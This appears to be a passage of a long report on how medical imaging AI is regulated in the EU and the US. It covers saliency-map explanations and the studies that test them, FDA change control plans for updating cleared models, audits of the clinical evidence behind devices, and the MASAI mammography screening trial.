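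Article 86 comes closest in the Act to giving patients a right to an explanation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, it covers decisions based on high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which deals with particular uses of AI. Medical devices normally become high-risk through Annex I instead. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I* lists the Medical Device Regulation among the product laws that trigger the high-risk rules. A device that is high-risk only through Annex I is therefore outside Article 86.

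Some products may fall under both annexes. Annex III includes systems for triaging emergency patients, so a maker of software that decides which patients an emergency department sees first would have to consider it. Software that reorders a radiologist's reading list fits that description less well, though one could argue that it is covered.

Even where Article 86 applies, the patient learns only what part the AI played and the main elements of the decision, not how a network scored the image. EU data protection law separately gives people a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions, and AlgoSoc interprets the AI Act as giving that right precedence. The right might matter for products such as ChestLink, which can issue a report that no doctor has read.

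### What the products provide

The rules require little explanation, and devices provide little. Of the 104 products that McNamara and colleagues examined, most of those that gave any explanation did so by marking a location. Five described a lesion in words, five gave measurements and one displayed similar cases. No product offered a counterfactual, an altered version of the image that would have changed the model's answer. These counts are generous, because the researchers counted location marks as explanations, even those that are simply the product's result. Excluding those would leave even more products with no explanation.

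A newer and larger survey appears to find far fewer explanations. Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, screened FDA's public summaries for 1,105 AI devices from 2021 to 2025 for evidence on six principles of trustworthy AI. One principle was explainability, which a summary could satisfy by reporting heatmaps or highlighted regions of importance. They excluded 586 summaries that had no relevant evidence, and only 18 of the remaining 519 reported a method of explanation.

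Those 18 are 3.5% of the summaries analysed, which is the figure in the paper, and 1.6% of the summaries screened. If the 586 summaries the team excluded really had no evidence on any of the six principles, they reported no explanations either, and the lower figure better measures how often summaries report one. But 128 of the 519 summaries that passed the filter also had no evidence on any of the principles. Passing seems to have depended partly on whether a summary contained certain keywords.

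Neither percentage measures how many products give explanations because, as Salih and colleagues acknowledge, a company can build a heatmap into its software and leave it out of the public summary. They must also have used a narrower definition of explanation than McNamara's team, who found about 20 detection products in a much smaller sample, all of which mark the image. The safest conclusion is that a hospital reading FDA's summaries will rarely learn whether a product explains its results, and will almost never find evidence that the explanations are any good. The yearly proportion did not rise steadily, never exceeded 5.5%, and was zero in 2023.

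Device reports often omit basic information too. Salih's team cite an earlier review of 692 FDA-cleared devices in which 81.6% of the reports gave no information on patients' ages.

### Do heatmaps describe the model?

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) raised the first serious doubts about heatmaps. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the learned values in trained image networks with random numbers, one layer at a time, and redrew the heatmaps. If a heatmap reflects what the model learned, it should change greatly when those values are replaced. Some did, including Grad-CAM's, but Guided Backpropagation kept producing nearly the same picture. It was largely tracing the edges of objects in the image, which doesn't require a working model.

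Passing this check shows little, since it only rules out pictures that have almost nothing to do with the model. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), Saporta and colleagues tested whether heatmaps point to the disease. They compared heatmaps from seven methods with outlines drawn by radiologists, and had other radiologists do the same task for comparison. All seven methods did significantly worse than the second group of radiologists. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but it fell furthest behind them on findings that were small or had complicated shapes, where a clinician might most want help.

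A poor match with the disease can have two causes. The heatmap may misrepresent a model that looked in the right place, or it may faithfully represent a model that looked in the wrong one. Saporta's comparison can't separate them. Lago and colleagues deal with this by dividing the quality of an explanation into four criteria:

| Criterion | Question | Way to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Do similar images get similar explanations? | Change the image slightly and compare the heatmaps |
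| Plausibility | Does the explanation match medical knowledge? | Compare the heatmap with the true location of the lesion |
| Fidelity | Does the explanation match the model? | Damage the model, or hide the highlighted area, and see what changes |
| Usefulness | Does the explanation help with the task? | Have clinicians do the task with and without it |

They tested the first three on 150 computer-generated mammograms, half of them with a lesion. Because the images were synthetic, the researchers knew exactly where each lesion was and could vary the radiation dose without exposing anyone. They changed the dose and rotated the images, then measured how similar the heatmaps were before and after. The model's accuracy stayed stable, but the similarity of the heatmaps fluctuated noticeably.

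A radiologist who saw the highlighted area move between two versions of the same image would have good reason to distrust the heatmap. But the experiment doesn't show whether the heatmap or the model was inconsistent. A network can reach the same correct answer from different features, and an accurate heatmap would then move. Some of the changes to the images were also large. In one example, the researchers rotated the image by 50 degrees, far more than the small variations the criterion is supposed to cover.

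Ablation CAM beat Eigen CAM on plausibility and fidelity, which makes sense because only Ablation CAM measures how each feature map affects the score. But the fidelity test relies on the assumption that a loss of accuracy after damage reflects a change in the model's reasoning, and the researchers acknowledge that the loss could have other causes. They also set no pass marks and did not test usefulness, which would have required clinicians.

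The order of the criteria is another problem. To save effort, they want an explanation to pass on consistency and plausibility before anyone assesses its fidelity. Suppose a model separates sick from healthy patients by reading text in the background of the image, an example they use. A faithful heatmap would highlight the text, and the procedure could discard it as implausible at the second step, even though it had exposed a serious fault. A developer looking for faults would do better to check fidelity first and treat an implausible but faithful heatmap as a warning.

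### Two methods, two winners

Even a careful test of explanations may reflect the heatmap method more than the model. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, trained three well-known networks to sort chest X-rays into five categories, including pneumonia, tuberculosis and normal. All three networks reached an AUC above 0.99. They compared each network's heatmaps before and after the final stage of training, using only the 2,430 test images that every network had classified correctly both times.

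They measured the overlap as the area that both heatmaps highlighted, divided by the area that either one highlighted. Identical maps have an overlap of 1. If each map highlights 100 pixels and they share 50, the overlap is 50 / 150, or 0.33.

| Network | Overlap with LayerCAM | Overlap with Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

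The model with the most stable explanations is InceptionV3 under one method and DenseNet201 under the other. Only these top two change places, and ResNet50V2 ranks last under both methods, so the paper overstates the difference when it calls it a complete reversal. The choice of method mattered much more for InceptionV3 on COVID-19 images, where the overlap was 0.720 with LayerCAM and 0.404 with Grad-CAM++.

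The final stage of training is supposed to change the network, so some change in the heatmaps is expected and may be accurate. But the result undermines any general claim that a product's explanations are stable. A company could try several explanation methods and report the most flattering one, much as it could choose among endpoints after a reader study. Elangovan and Ting want regulatory submissions to name the method used, which would take almost no effort, and want companies to check claims about explanations with more than one method.

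### Do explanations help clinicians?

The most informative trial on this point tested whether heatmaps protect clinicians from being misled by a biased model. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked them to judge whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. For some cases the clinicians saw predictions from a reasonably accurate model, and for others from a model with a deliberate bias, such as diagnosing pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps with the predictions.

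On their own, the clinicians were right 73% of the time.

| Help from the model | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard model, no heatmap | +2.9 |
| Standard model, with heatmap | +4.4 |
| Biased model, no heatmap | −11.3 |
| Biased model, with heatmap | −9.1 |

The heatmaps for the biased model highlighted parts of the X-ray that had nothing to do with the diagnosis, which should have been a warning. Showing them recovered about two of the eleven points lost with the biased model. That difference could easily be due to chance, since its confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The trial therefore does not rule out a modest benefit, but even a gain of 7.2 points would fall well short of making up the loss.

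Most participants were general hospital clinicians working through written cases online. Radiologists, or people with more practice at reading heatmaps, might do better. The result still weakens the case for relying on users to catch a model's faults, because these clinicians mostly missed gross ones.

*Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) tested 220 physicians, including 132 radiologists, as they read chest X-rays with advice from an AI system. Some saw the important area highlighted, and others saw similar images from earlier patients. When the advice was correct, accuracy was 92.8% with highlighting and 85.3% with similar images. When the advice was wrong, accuracy was only 23.6% with highlighting and 26.1% with similar images. The study compared two kinds of explanation, so it can't show whether either is better than none. But an explanation that helps physicians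 accept correct advice does not necessarily help them reject wrong advice, and a reader study that reports only average accuracy could hide the difference.

Lago's team cite other experiments that support the same conclusion. In one, readers did worse when researchers deliberately gave them incorrect computer marks. In another, people took 140% longer with a complicated diagram of a model's reasoning, while ordinary heatmaps did not change their speed. After the designers added interactive arrows to the diagram, response times fell by 30% and accuracy improved by 30%. So the design of an explanation matters a good deal, and the failure of one type is weak evidence that other types will fail.

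### Validation or explanation?

The philosopher Alex John London argued for relying on validation in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and lithium's mechanism remained uncertain long after psychiatrists adopted it. They had good reason to use both drugs because patients got better. Many other treatments had convincing explanations but failed when tested. In London's view, insisting on an explanation could mean choosing a less accurate model, which would harm patients.

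Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* that heatmaps can make a model seem to reason like a doctor, whether or not it does. If a heatmap highlights part of a lung, the radiologist still has to guess which feature there the model used, and the natural guess is the one a radiologist would have looked for. They recommend focusing on thorough validation across different groups of patients instead.

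The comparison with drugs is weak in one respect. A network may depend on a feature found only in images from the hospitals that supplied its training data, whereas aspirin works through much the same chemistry in every hospital. If the test images come from those same hospitals, the network will pass. A good explanation could expose the problem before the product reached a hospital where the feature is missing. Testing at new sites could also expose it, but only if the company or the regulator thought to choose sites without that feature.

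Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, accepts much of the criticism of heatmaps and concludes that developers should build models whose actual steps people can follow. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), she points out that a separate explanation can't match a complex model completely, because it would then be as complex as the model. Some of its explanations must therefore be wrong, and the user can't tell which. Her group later produced a mammography model that compares parts of a lesion's edge with stored examples and bases its score on those comparisons. Borra and colleagues reply that transparent models, such as linear models and decision trees, often lack the capacity that imaging requires. Rudin disputes that this trade-off is unavoidable, and her group's example-based network is neither a linear model nor a decision tree.

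Clinicians' organisations have a more practical reason for wanting something to check. Radiologists remain responsible for the patient, and if a model gives them only a score, they can only follow it or ignore it. Lago's team report that the American Medical Association wants AI tools designed to be transparent and explainable. They also quote an American College of Radiology workshop, which concluded that clinical use would stay limited until developers had dealt more fully with "safety, effectiveness, reliability, and transparency", a list that does not mention explanations.

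Much of what clinicians want may not require an explanation of the model. A radiologist can check a box around a fracture or a measurement of a lesion against the image without knowing how the network works. This is a good argument for checkable outputs wherever the task allows them. But nobody can confirm a five-year risk score, such as the one Clairity Breast produces, by looking at the image.

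On present evidence, a regulator would be wrong to accept a heatmap as a substitute for measured accuracy. Heatmap methods disagree with one another, some barely depend on the model, and clinicians who saw heatmaps still followed a badly biased system. Ghassemi and her colleagues are right about the heatmaps now in use. The case against the kind of model Rudin advocates is much weaker, because most of these experiments tested explanatory images added to a network after it was built. The experiments also didn't test the more direct methods that researchers use to study the internals of frontier models.

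A company that says its explanations make a device safer could test the claim by adding one condition to an ordinary reader study. Clinicians would read cases unaided, then with the model's result, and then with both the result and the explanation. Some of the results would be deliberately wrong. FDA's special controls already require evidence that clinicians read better with the device, but that evidence need not show how much of the improvement comes from the explanation or how the model's mistakes affect readers.

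## Changing a cleared model: from locked algorithms to updates agreed in advance

Regulators rely mainly on measured accuracy, and retraining a model puts those measurements out of date. Retraining can change millions of a network's internal values, and nobody can tell by reading them whether the new version is better, so it has to be tested again. The new version may be more accurate on average and still miss cancers that the old one caught.

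FDA therefore authorised the early deep learning products as locked algorithms. Healthcare Dive reported in December 2024 that the AI devices then on the market were still locked.

### Locked, deterministic and learning in use

A deterministic model gives the same output for the same input. A locked one must also stay unchanged in use.

| Model | Same image, run twice in a row | Same image, a month later |
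|---|---|---|
| Locked | Same result | Same result, unless the company has released a new version |
| Fixed, but with a random step | Result may differ | Result may differ |
| Learns in use | Usually the same result | Result may differ |

A language model that drafts reports can belong in the middle row, because its internal values stay fixed but it picks words partly at random. A model that learns in use can be deterministic at any given moment, even though its values change as it takes in new cases.

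Locking a model also doesn't guarantee that a patient gets the same result every time, because a second photograph of the same eye is a slightly different input, as the repeat tests of IDx-DR showed.

### From a discussion paper to a statute

In April 2019, FDA suggested an alternative to filing a new application for every significant change, in a discussion paper called *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*. A company would describe the changes it expected to make and how it would make them, and FDA would review both along with the device. For a change that went beyond the plan but kept the same intended use, FDA suggested a "focused review" (Mulero, *FDA Proposes Regulatory Framework for AI- and Machine Learning-Driven SaMD*, 2019). The discussion paper did not set official policy, and FDA acknowledged that it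 might need new legal powers to implement the approach fully, according to Covington's *FDA Outlines Proposed Framework for Regulating Artificial Intelligence Software* (2019).

FDA authorised the first device with such a plan in February 2020, before Congress had acted. The device, Caption Guidance, helps people without specialist training take ultrasound images of the heart by telling them how to move the probe and judging when the view is good enough. Because it took the De Novo route, FDA could use the special controls for that type of device to require a change protocol with pass marks for testing. It was a fairly low-risk first case because a cardiologist still interpreted the images and would often be able to see that an update had made them worse.

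Congress gave FDA the missing powers in December 2022 through section 515C of the main US law on medical devices. Under that section, a company needs no new application for a change that is consistent with an authorised plan. FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, explains that the section covers every kind of device, not only software.

Section 515C also requires a competitor that uses such a device as its predicate to compare its product with the version FDA reviewed, not with later versions that the first company updated under its plan. This keeps unreviewed changes out of the chain of predicates. But until FDA clears the updated version in a later application, a new product may only have to match a version its rival has already improved.

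FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) contains the detailed recommendations and followed a draft from April 2023. FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025, according to its page for that version. Judging by the summary in Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025), the reissue kept the same three-part plan.

Plans are optional. A company whose device is already on the market has to file a new application to add one. If FDA and the company cannot agree on a plan, FDA may authorise the device once the company withdraws the plan.

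### A plan for a new scanner

Suppose a company sells triage software that flags collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. FDA cleared the software for scanners from two manufacturers, and the company expects hospitals to start buying a third manufacturer's portable scanner. The company's application included a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The example is invented, but the plan's three parts are the ones FDA recommends.

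In the description of changes, the company lists exactly what it wants to alter. The software will accept chest X-rays of adults from the portable scanner. The condition, the patients and the users stay the same. Engineers will release the update by hand, no more than once a year, and give every hospital the same version. FDA wants companies to specify these details because an automatic update, or one tailored to a single hospital, carries different risks from a manual update that is the same everywhere.

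The modification protocol sets out how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test its performance and release the update. The company will collect X-rays from eight hospitals, five for training and three for testing. Three radiologists will set the reference standard by majority vote, as they did for the original device. Only the last layers of the network may change. Before release, the company must update the labelling, tell users what is different and have a way to restore the old version.

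In the impact assessment, the company weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together. Hospitals use portable scanners for patients too ill to leave their beds, so more of those X-rays will show a collapsed lung. The network might learn to treat the look of a portable image as a sign of disease. The company therefore plans to include plenty of portable X-rays without a collapsed lung in the training and test data. If the plan also included a lower threshold for alerts, the company would have to consider how many false alerts the two changes might cause together.

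A year later, the company retrains the model and tests it on 1,000 X-rays from each type of scanner, 400 with a collapsed lung and 600 without.

| Test (invented) | Result | 95% interval | Whole interval must be above | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, new scanner | 92.0% | 89.3% to 94.7% | 87% | Pass |
| Specificity, new scanner | 88.0% | 85.4% to 90.6% | 85% | Pass |
| Change in sensitivity, old scanners | −2.5 points | −5.0 to 0.0 | −3 points | Fail |
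| Change in specificity, old scanners | +0.5 points | −1.2 to 2.2 | −3 points | Pass |

The retrained model works on the new scanner but seems to have got worse on the old ones, where it caught 8 collapsed lungs that the original had missed and missed 18 that the original had caught. The change in sensitivity is (8 − 18) / 400, or −2.5 points. That is within the permitted margin of 3 points, but the interval extends well beyond the margin, so the company can't rule out a loss larger than the margin allows.

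The FDA recommends comparing each update with both the latest version and the original. The comparison with the original keeps small losses in performance from adding up over several updates, as they can in a chain of predicate devices.

### After a failed test

Under FDA's guidance, a company that cannot resolve a test failure should record it and not make the change. The company may retest if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan, such as a batch of corrupted image files. If it releases the failed update anyway, the device generally becomes legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and FDA can take steps such as seizing it.

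But the company judges its own test results, and FDA does not see them before release. When the company next applies for something, FDA does not intend to review again whether updates made under the plan were adequate. FDA has refused to let experienced companies such as Harrison.ai skip review, but a plan is different because FDA agrees to the test and the pass mark beforehand. If the plan is well written, the company can't pick the more flattering of two analyses afterwards, as QuantX's maker could have done without a reviewer.

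The safeguard weakens if the company can keep trying. In the invented example, a model with a true sensitivity of 87% on the new scanner doesn't deserve to pass, but it has about a 4% chance of passing by luck. If the company tested ten such models on the same scanner, and their mistakes were independent, the chance that at least one would pass is about one in three:

1 − 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.34

Retrained versions of one network tend to make similar mistakes, so the real chance of passing by luck alone would be lower. But developers who reuse the same test images learn from each failure. If they see that the model missed small collapses near the top of the lung, they can add similar images to the training data until the score improves. The model may be better at those cases, but the test set no longer represents cases the developers know nothing about.

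FDA asks companies that plan to reuse test data how they will prevent overfitting to it, but does not prescribe a method or a maximum number of attempts. Using new test images for every update would be the cleanest solution, but paying experts to label them is expensive. A cheaper option is to have an outside group hold the images and report only whether the model passed or failed, though each result still reveals a little information about the test set.

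Companies have begun to use their plans. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. The new version had to meet the endpoints for sensitivity and specificity that applied to the original, with no patient appearing in both the training and the test data. It also had to do no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients. This comparison matters because the endpoints are minimum scores, which a less accurate update could still meet if the original had comfortably exceeded them.

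### Changes that need a new application

A plan has to keep the device within its intended use. FDA's guidance contains hypothetical cases that show where the line falls.

| Device | Allowed under its plan | Needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Triage software for misplaced feeding tubes | Higher sensitivity, more types of X-ray machine | Flagging collapsed lungs as well |
| Software that analyses skin lesions | More smartphones with a good enough camera | A heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients |
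| Monitor for intensive care patients | Fewer false alarms | Predicting a crisis before it starts |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for a group of patients with one condition | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |

In the feeding tube case, the company uses X-rays it already has to train the model to find collapsed lungs. The new function is exactly as sensitive and specific as the old one, but the company still needs to submit a new application. This is consistent with FDA's answer to Harrison.ai that good performance on one condition doesn't carry over easily to another.

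The rules are stricter in the ventilator case. The plan listed the change, but the company could not use the reference standard it had promised. Being unable to follow the protocol counts as a deviation even if the substitute is just as good, and the company usually has to apply again. Changing the plan itself also generally requires an application.

The guidance covers models that learn in use. FDA will consider plans for automatic updates and suggests that companies limit how much the model can change. The guidance gives much less detail on how to test such a model. With a manual update, the company can finish testing a version before anyone uses it on patients. A model that adapts separately at 200 hospitals becomes 200 different models, and each would need its own steady supply of images with known correct answers.

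### Few imaging devices have a plan

The newest count, *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, uses FDA data up to April 2026. It found that 34 of the 870 radiology AI devices on the market or cleared for sale had such a plan. FDA cleared 22 of the 34 in 2025.

The total of 870 includes products much older than the idea of a change plan, so it is a poor measure of uptake among new ones. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) is a better source for that. It covered 794 AI devices from all specialties that FDA authorised between 2023 and 2025, and only 43 (5.4%) had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

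Interest seems to be greater than those figures suggest. Allyn quotes an FDA medical officer's count of more than 350 submissions with plans and more than 110 authorised devices, though these may include devices without AI. Some of the other submissions may still have been under review, so the two numbers don't give a refusal rate. Dabek's team concluded that companies face barriers nobody has yet identified. One plausible barrier is the work of setting pass marks and data requirements for an update the company may never make. Companies may also see less need for a plan because ordinary review can be quick, as when FDA cleared a new version of ContaCT in 22 days.

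Most of the radiology plans cover retraining on more data, compatibility with more equipment, or optimising the algorithm. On a scale of 0 to 8 based on FDA's recommendations, their public summaries scored from 0 to 8, with an average of 5. No summary described continuous performance monitoring or how much decline would trigger retraining. The confidential plans may contain both, but a hospital choosing a product can't check.

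FDA's public summary of a device gives the accuracy of the version the agency reviewed. After an update under the plan, the current figures should be in the labelling, so a hospital that relies on the summary when buying the device may be reading about a version no longer in use.

### Europe permits planned changes but leaves the details open

European notified bodies have been more sceptical of models that learn in use. In a questionnaire on AI in medical devices, published in 2024 by their association, Team-NB, they say they consider such a device certifiable only if the manufacturer has taken measures to keep it operating safely within the scope of its validation. In practice, this pushes manufacturers towards locked models, or towards limiting learning so tightly that they can test the full range of possible changes beforehand.

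The AI Act is more permissive. Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Changes do not count as substantial if the manufacturer set them out at the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation. The exemption refers specifically to systems that continue to learn after they go on sale.

*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how precisely a manufacturer must define planned changes, so "retrain on new data when available" might satisfy one notified body and not another. It also notes that the Medical Device Regulation has no matching concept of substantial modification and relies mainly on the manufacturer's quality system and the notified body's oversight. A planned update could therefore be exempt from a new assessment under the AI Act but still need the notified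 body's attention under device law. Manufacturers have until August 2028, when the AI Act's requirements start to apply to medical devices, to find out how notified bodies will handle the overlap.

### Can locking a model cause harm?

In *Algorithms on regulatory lockdown in medicine* (*Science*, 2019), Babic, Gerke, Evgeniou and Cohen objected to the emphasis on locking. A locked model stays the same while patients, equipment and medical practice change, so its test results gradually stop reflecting current conditions. They wanted regulators to focus less on whether an algorithm changes and more on whether it remains reliable on new data, which would require continuous monitoring.

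In an invented example, a triage model gives each X-ray a score from 0 to 100 and sends an alert at 50 or above. A hospital buys a scanner with sharper images, which raises every score by 5 points. If 8% of healthy patients used to score between 45 and 50, they now trigger alerts, and specificity falls from 90% to 82% even though the software hasn't changed.

The same imaging finding can come to indicate a different disease. Before 2020, a certain hazy pattern in both lungs suggested one of a handful of diagnoses. During the pandemic it very often meant COVID-19, which no earlier model could have been trained to recognize. Retraining is the only real solution, but a company that has to apply for permission each time may put it off.

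Babic and colleagues are right that locking guarantees less than it seems to. It ensures that the hospital runs the model the company tested, but not that the hospital's patients resemble those in the test. This does not mean that models should learn in use. An imaging model that learns from radiologists' reports may be learning from its own output, because the radiologists saw its flags before writing those reports. If they accept a mistaken flag, the mistake becomes a training label. A model can also get better at recent cases while getting worse at older or rarer ones, as in the scanner example, and if no one tests the updated model before release, patients are the first to be exposed to the loss.

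Change plans answer the part of the objection about delay. A company that foresees a new scanner can retrain, test and release its model without waiting for FDA, and hospitals still get a fixed version with known results. Plans help much less with changes that nobody foresaw. A company writing a plan in 2019 could have allowed for more scanners, but not for COVID-19. Companies also can't easily plan for updates they don't control, such as a supplier's changes to an underlying foundation model.

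Plans also permit updates without requiring them. Under FDA's guidance, a manufacturer that never makes the changes in its plan has not deviated from it, and about 95% of recent AI devices have no plan. The objection from 2019 therefore still applies to most products. A regulator could address it by requiring manufacturers to retest locked models on recent images at fixed intervals, whether or not they want to change anything. Letting models adapt on their own would be a risky alternative.

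## Since 2021: how strong the clinical evidence behind marketed devices is

A change plan compares an updated model with the original's test results, so it is only as reliable as those tests. In 2021, a Stanford University team published a study in *Nature Medicine* of how companies had tested their devices, and several larger audits have followed. *Toward Stronger FDA Approval Standards for AI Medical Devices* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) summarises the study for policymakers.

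A review of FDA's public summaries for 130 AI devices authorised from 2015 to 2020 found that companies had tested 126 of them only on data collected beforehand. None of the 54 devices that the reviewers rated as high-risk had a prospective study. Fifty-nine summaries gave no sample size, and the median sample size among the rest was 300. Only 17 of the 130 summaries reported results by sex, race or another demographic group.

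Most summaries (93) did not report testing at more than one site. To show why this matters, the team trained three versions of a network to detect collapsed lungs, each on X-rays from a different American hospital, and tested each version on X-rays from all three. Accuracy dropped substantially when versions were tested on X-rays from another hospital. At the Boston hospital, the gap in AUC between white and Black patients was 0.024 with the version trained there, but 0.043 and 0.109 with the other two. These were the researchers' own models, so the experiment doesn't show how often marketed products have this fault.

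### Four larger audits

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) used data that six people extracted by hand from the summaries of 691 devices. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) covered 903 devices in a similar way. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) used the language model GPT-4.1 on 1,227 summaries. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) searched for registered clinical trials linked to each device.

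| Audit | Devices | Authorised up to | With prospective evidence | With patient outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 130 | December 2020 | 4 (3%) | not counted |
| Lin and colleagues | 691 | July 2023 | 53 (8%) | 3 |
| Windecker and colleagues | 903 | August 2024 | 53 (6%) | not counted |
| Li and colleagues | 1,227 | July 2025 | about 10% | not counted |
| Abulibdeh and colleagues | 1,357 | December 2025 | 30 (2%) | 3 |

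The share of devices with prospective evidence ranges from 2% to 10% across the audits, partly because the teams counted different things. Lin's team counted any data a company had collected prospectively, while Abulibdeh's counted only registered trials. The two audits that looked for randomised trials found few, with 6 in Lin's and 12 in Windecker's.

Gaps in the summaries also affect the percentages. Windecker and colleagues found a clinical performance study for 505 devices and an explicit statement that there was none for 218. The summaries for the other 180 had no information either way. Of the 505 studies, 259 had no stated design. Among the 246 with a stated design, 53 (more than a fifth) were prospective or randomised. The share among all 505 is probably lower, since a company with a prospective study has good reason to mention it.

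Li's team checked the language model's labels against human labels from Stanford, and the two matched on whether a study was prospective for 97% of the 130 devices. But in a further check of 78 summaries, about 6% of those the model had labelled as having no prospective testing did have some. If that rate held for the whole set, the true share with prospective testing would be nearer 14% than 10%. The trend is more informative than the level. Prospective testing stayed roughly flat over the years, while the share of summaries mentioning several sites rose from 20% to over 50%. Companies seem to have responded to the criticism about testing at too few sites, which was cheaper to address than the lack of prospective testing.

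Test sets have not obviously grown. The median in Lin's audit was again 300 patients. If half of them have the disease, a measured sensitivity of 90% has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. For a group that makes up a tenth of the patients, the margin is about 15 points, so only the largest differences between groups would be detectable.

### What a public summary leaves out

The summaries that Li's team analysed averaged 11 pages, whereas a full submission often has hundreds. A sample size missing from a summary may therefore be in the confidential file, where FDA's reviewers would have seen it. Abulibdeh and colleagues accept that missing publications do not prove poor oversight, but they object that hospitals and patients can't check the evidence for themselves. The audits support that objection well.

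Many of the devices, such as programs that reduce noise in a scan or measure the volume of an organ, are also sold without any claim that a trial of patients' health could sensibly test. Sensitivity doesn't apply to a noise filter, and the natural way to test a measuring tool is to check its measurements. The audits' headline figures all include such devices. A count limited to software marketed to find disease, or to change who gets treated first, would be a fairer test of the regulators.

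The "3" in the title of Abulibdeh's census depends on how the team searched for trials. They collected trial registration numbers from FDA's summary pages and ran automated literature searches for product names together with words such as "mortality" and "readmission". They found linked trials for 34 devices, and in three of these the main outcome was something that matters directly to patients, such as survival or the ability to function. In radiology, only 3 of 1,059 devices had a linked trial of any kind.

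But FDA's summaries describe the evidence at clearance, so a trial that starts afterwards will rarely appear in them. The census lists no trial run in a single country outside the United States, so it seems to have missed a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women. That trial used Transpara, which *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes as FDA-approved and CE-marked. The abstract of the trial's main results doesn't name the product, so a search for product names could easily miss it. The number of devices tested on patients' outcomes is certainly small, but the census count is a minimum.

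### The case for proportionate evidence

Regulators argue in their defence that evidence should be proportionate to risk. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, a 2026 article on the language of AI, supports this principle for medical software but criticises regulators for offering too little guidance on how to test such software. FDA followed the principle when it accepted stored scans as evidence for ContaCT and a prospective trial for IDx-DR. American law also requires the agency to ask for the least burdensome evidence that will answer its question.

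James Zou, a critic and co-author of the Stanford study, told Medical Xpress (2021), "We don't want things to be overregulated", but asked for rigorous evaluation, especially in high-risk uses. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that the gaps matter for safety. It links missing information about clinical studies to more recalls, though with wide uncertainty.

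Proportionality works if a regulator can use accuracy on stored images and some reasoning about the clinic to predict how the software will affect patients. Trials have now tested such predictions for a few products.

### MASAI: more cancers found with less reading

The Swedish trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), randomly assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022 to either ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or screening with Transpara. The software scored each exam from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the exams that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Radiologists also saw the software's findings as they read.

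*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, reports that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other group, with 44% less reading work in the AI group. Recall rates in an interim analysis were 2.2% and 2.0% respectively, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. The higher detection rate is a change from older mammography software, which had not raised the number of cancers found in American clinics.

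Finding more cancers helps only if some of them would otherwise have done harm, so the trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to show that AI screening was at most 20% worse, and the upper bound of 1.18 is just within that limit. The confidence interval also includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

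Sensitivity did rise significantly, from 73.8% to 80.5%, but this adds less than it appears to. The trial's sensitivity depends on the two rates already given:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

With AI, sensitivity was 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. If the software had found the same extra cancers without preventing any interval cancers, sensitivity would still have been 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.76), or 78.4%. About two-thirds of the gain therefore comes from finding more cancers, and finding harmless ones would have raised sensitivity just as much.

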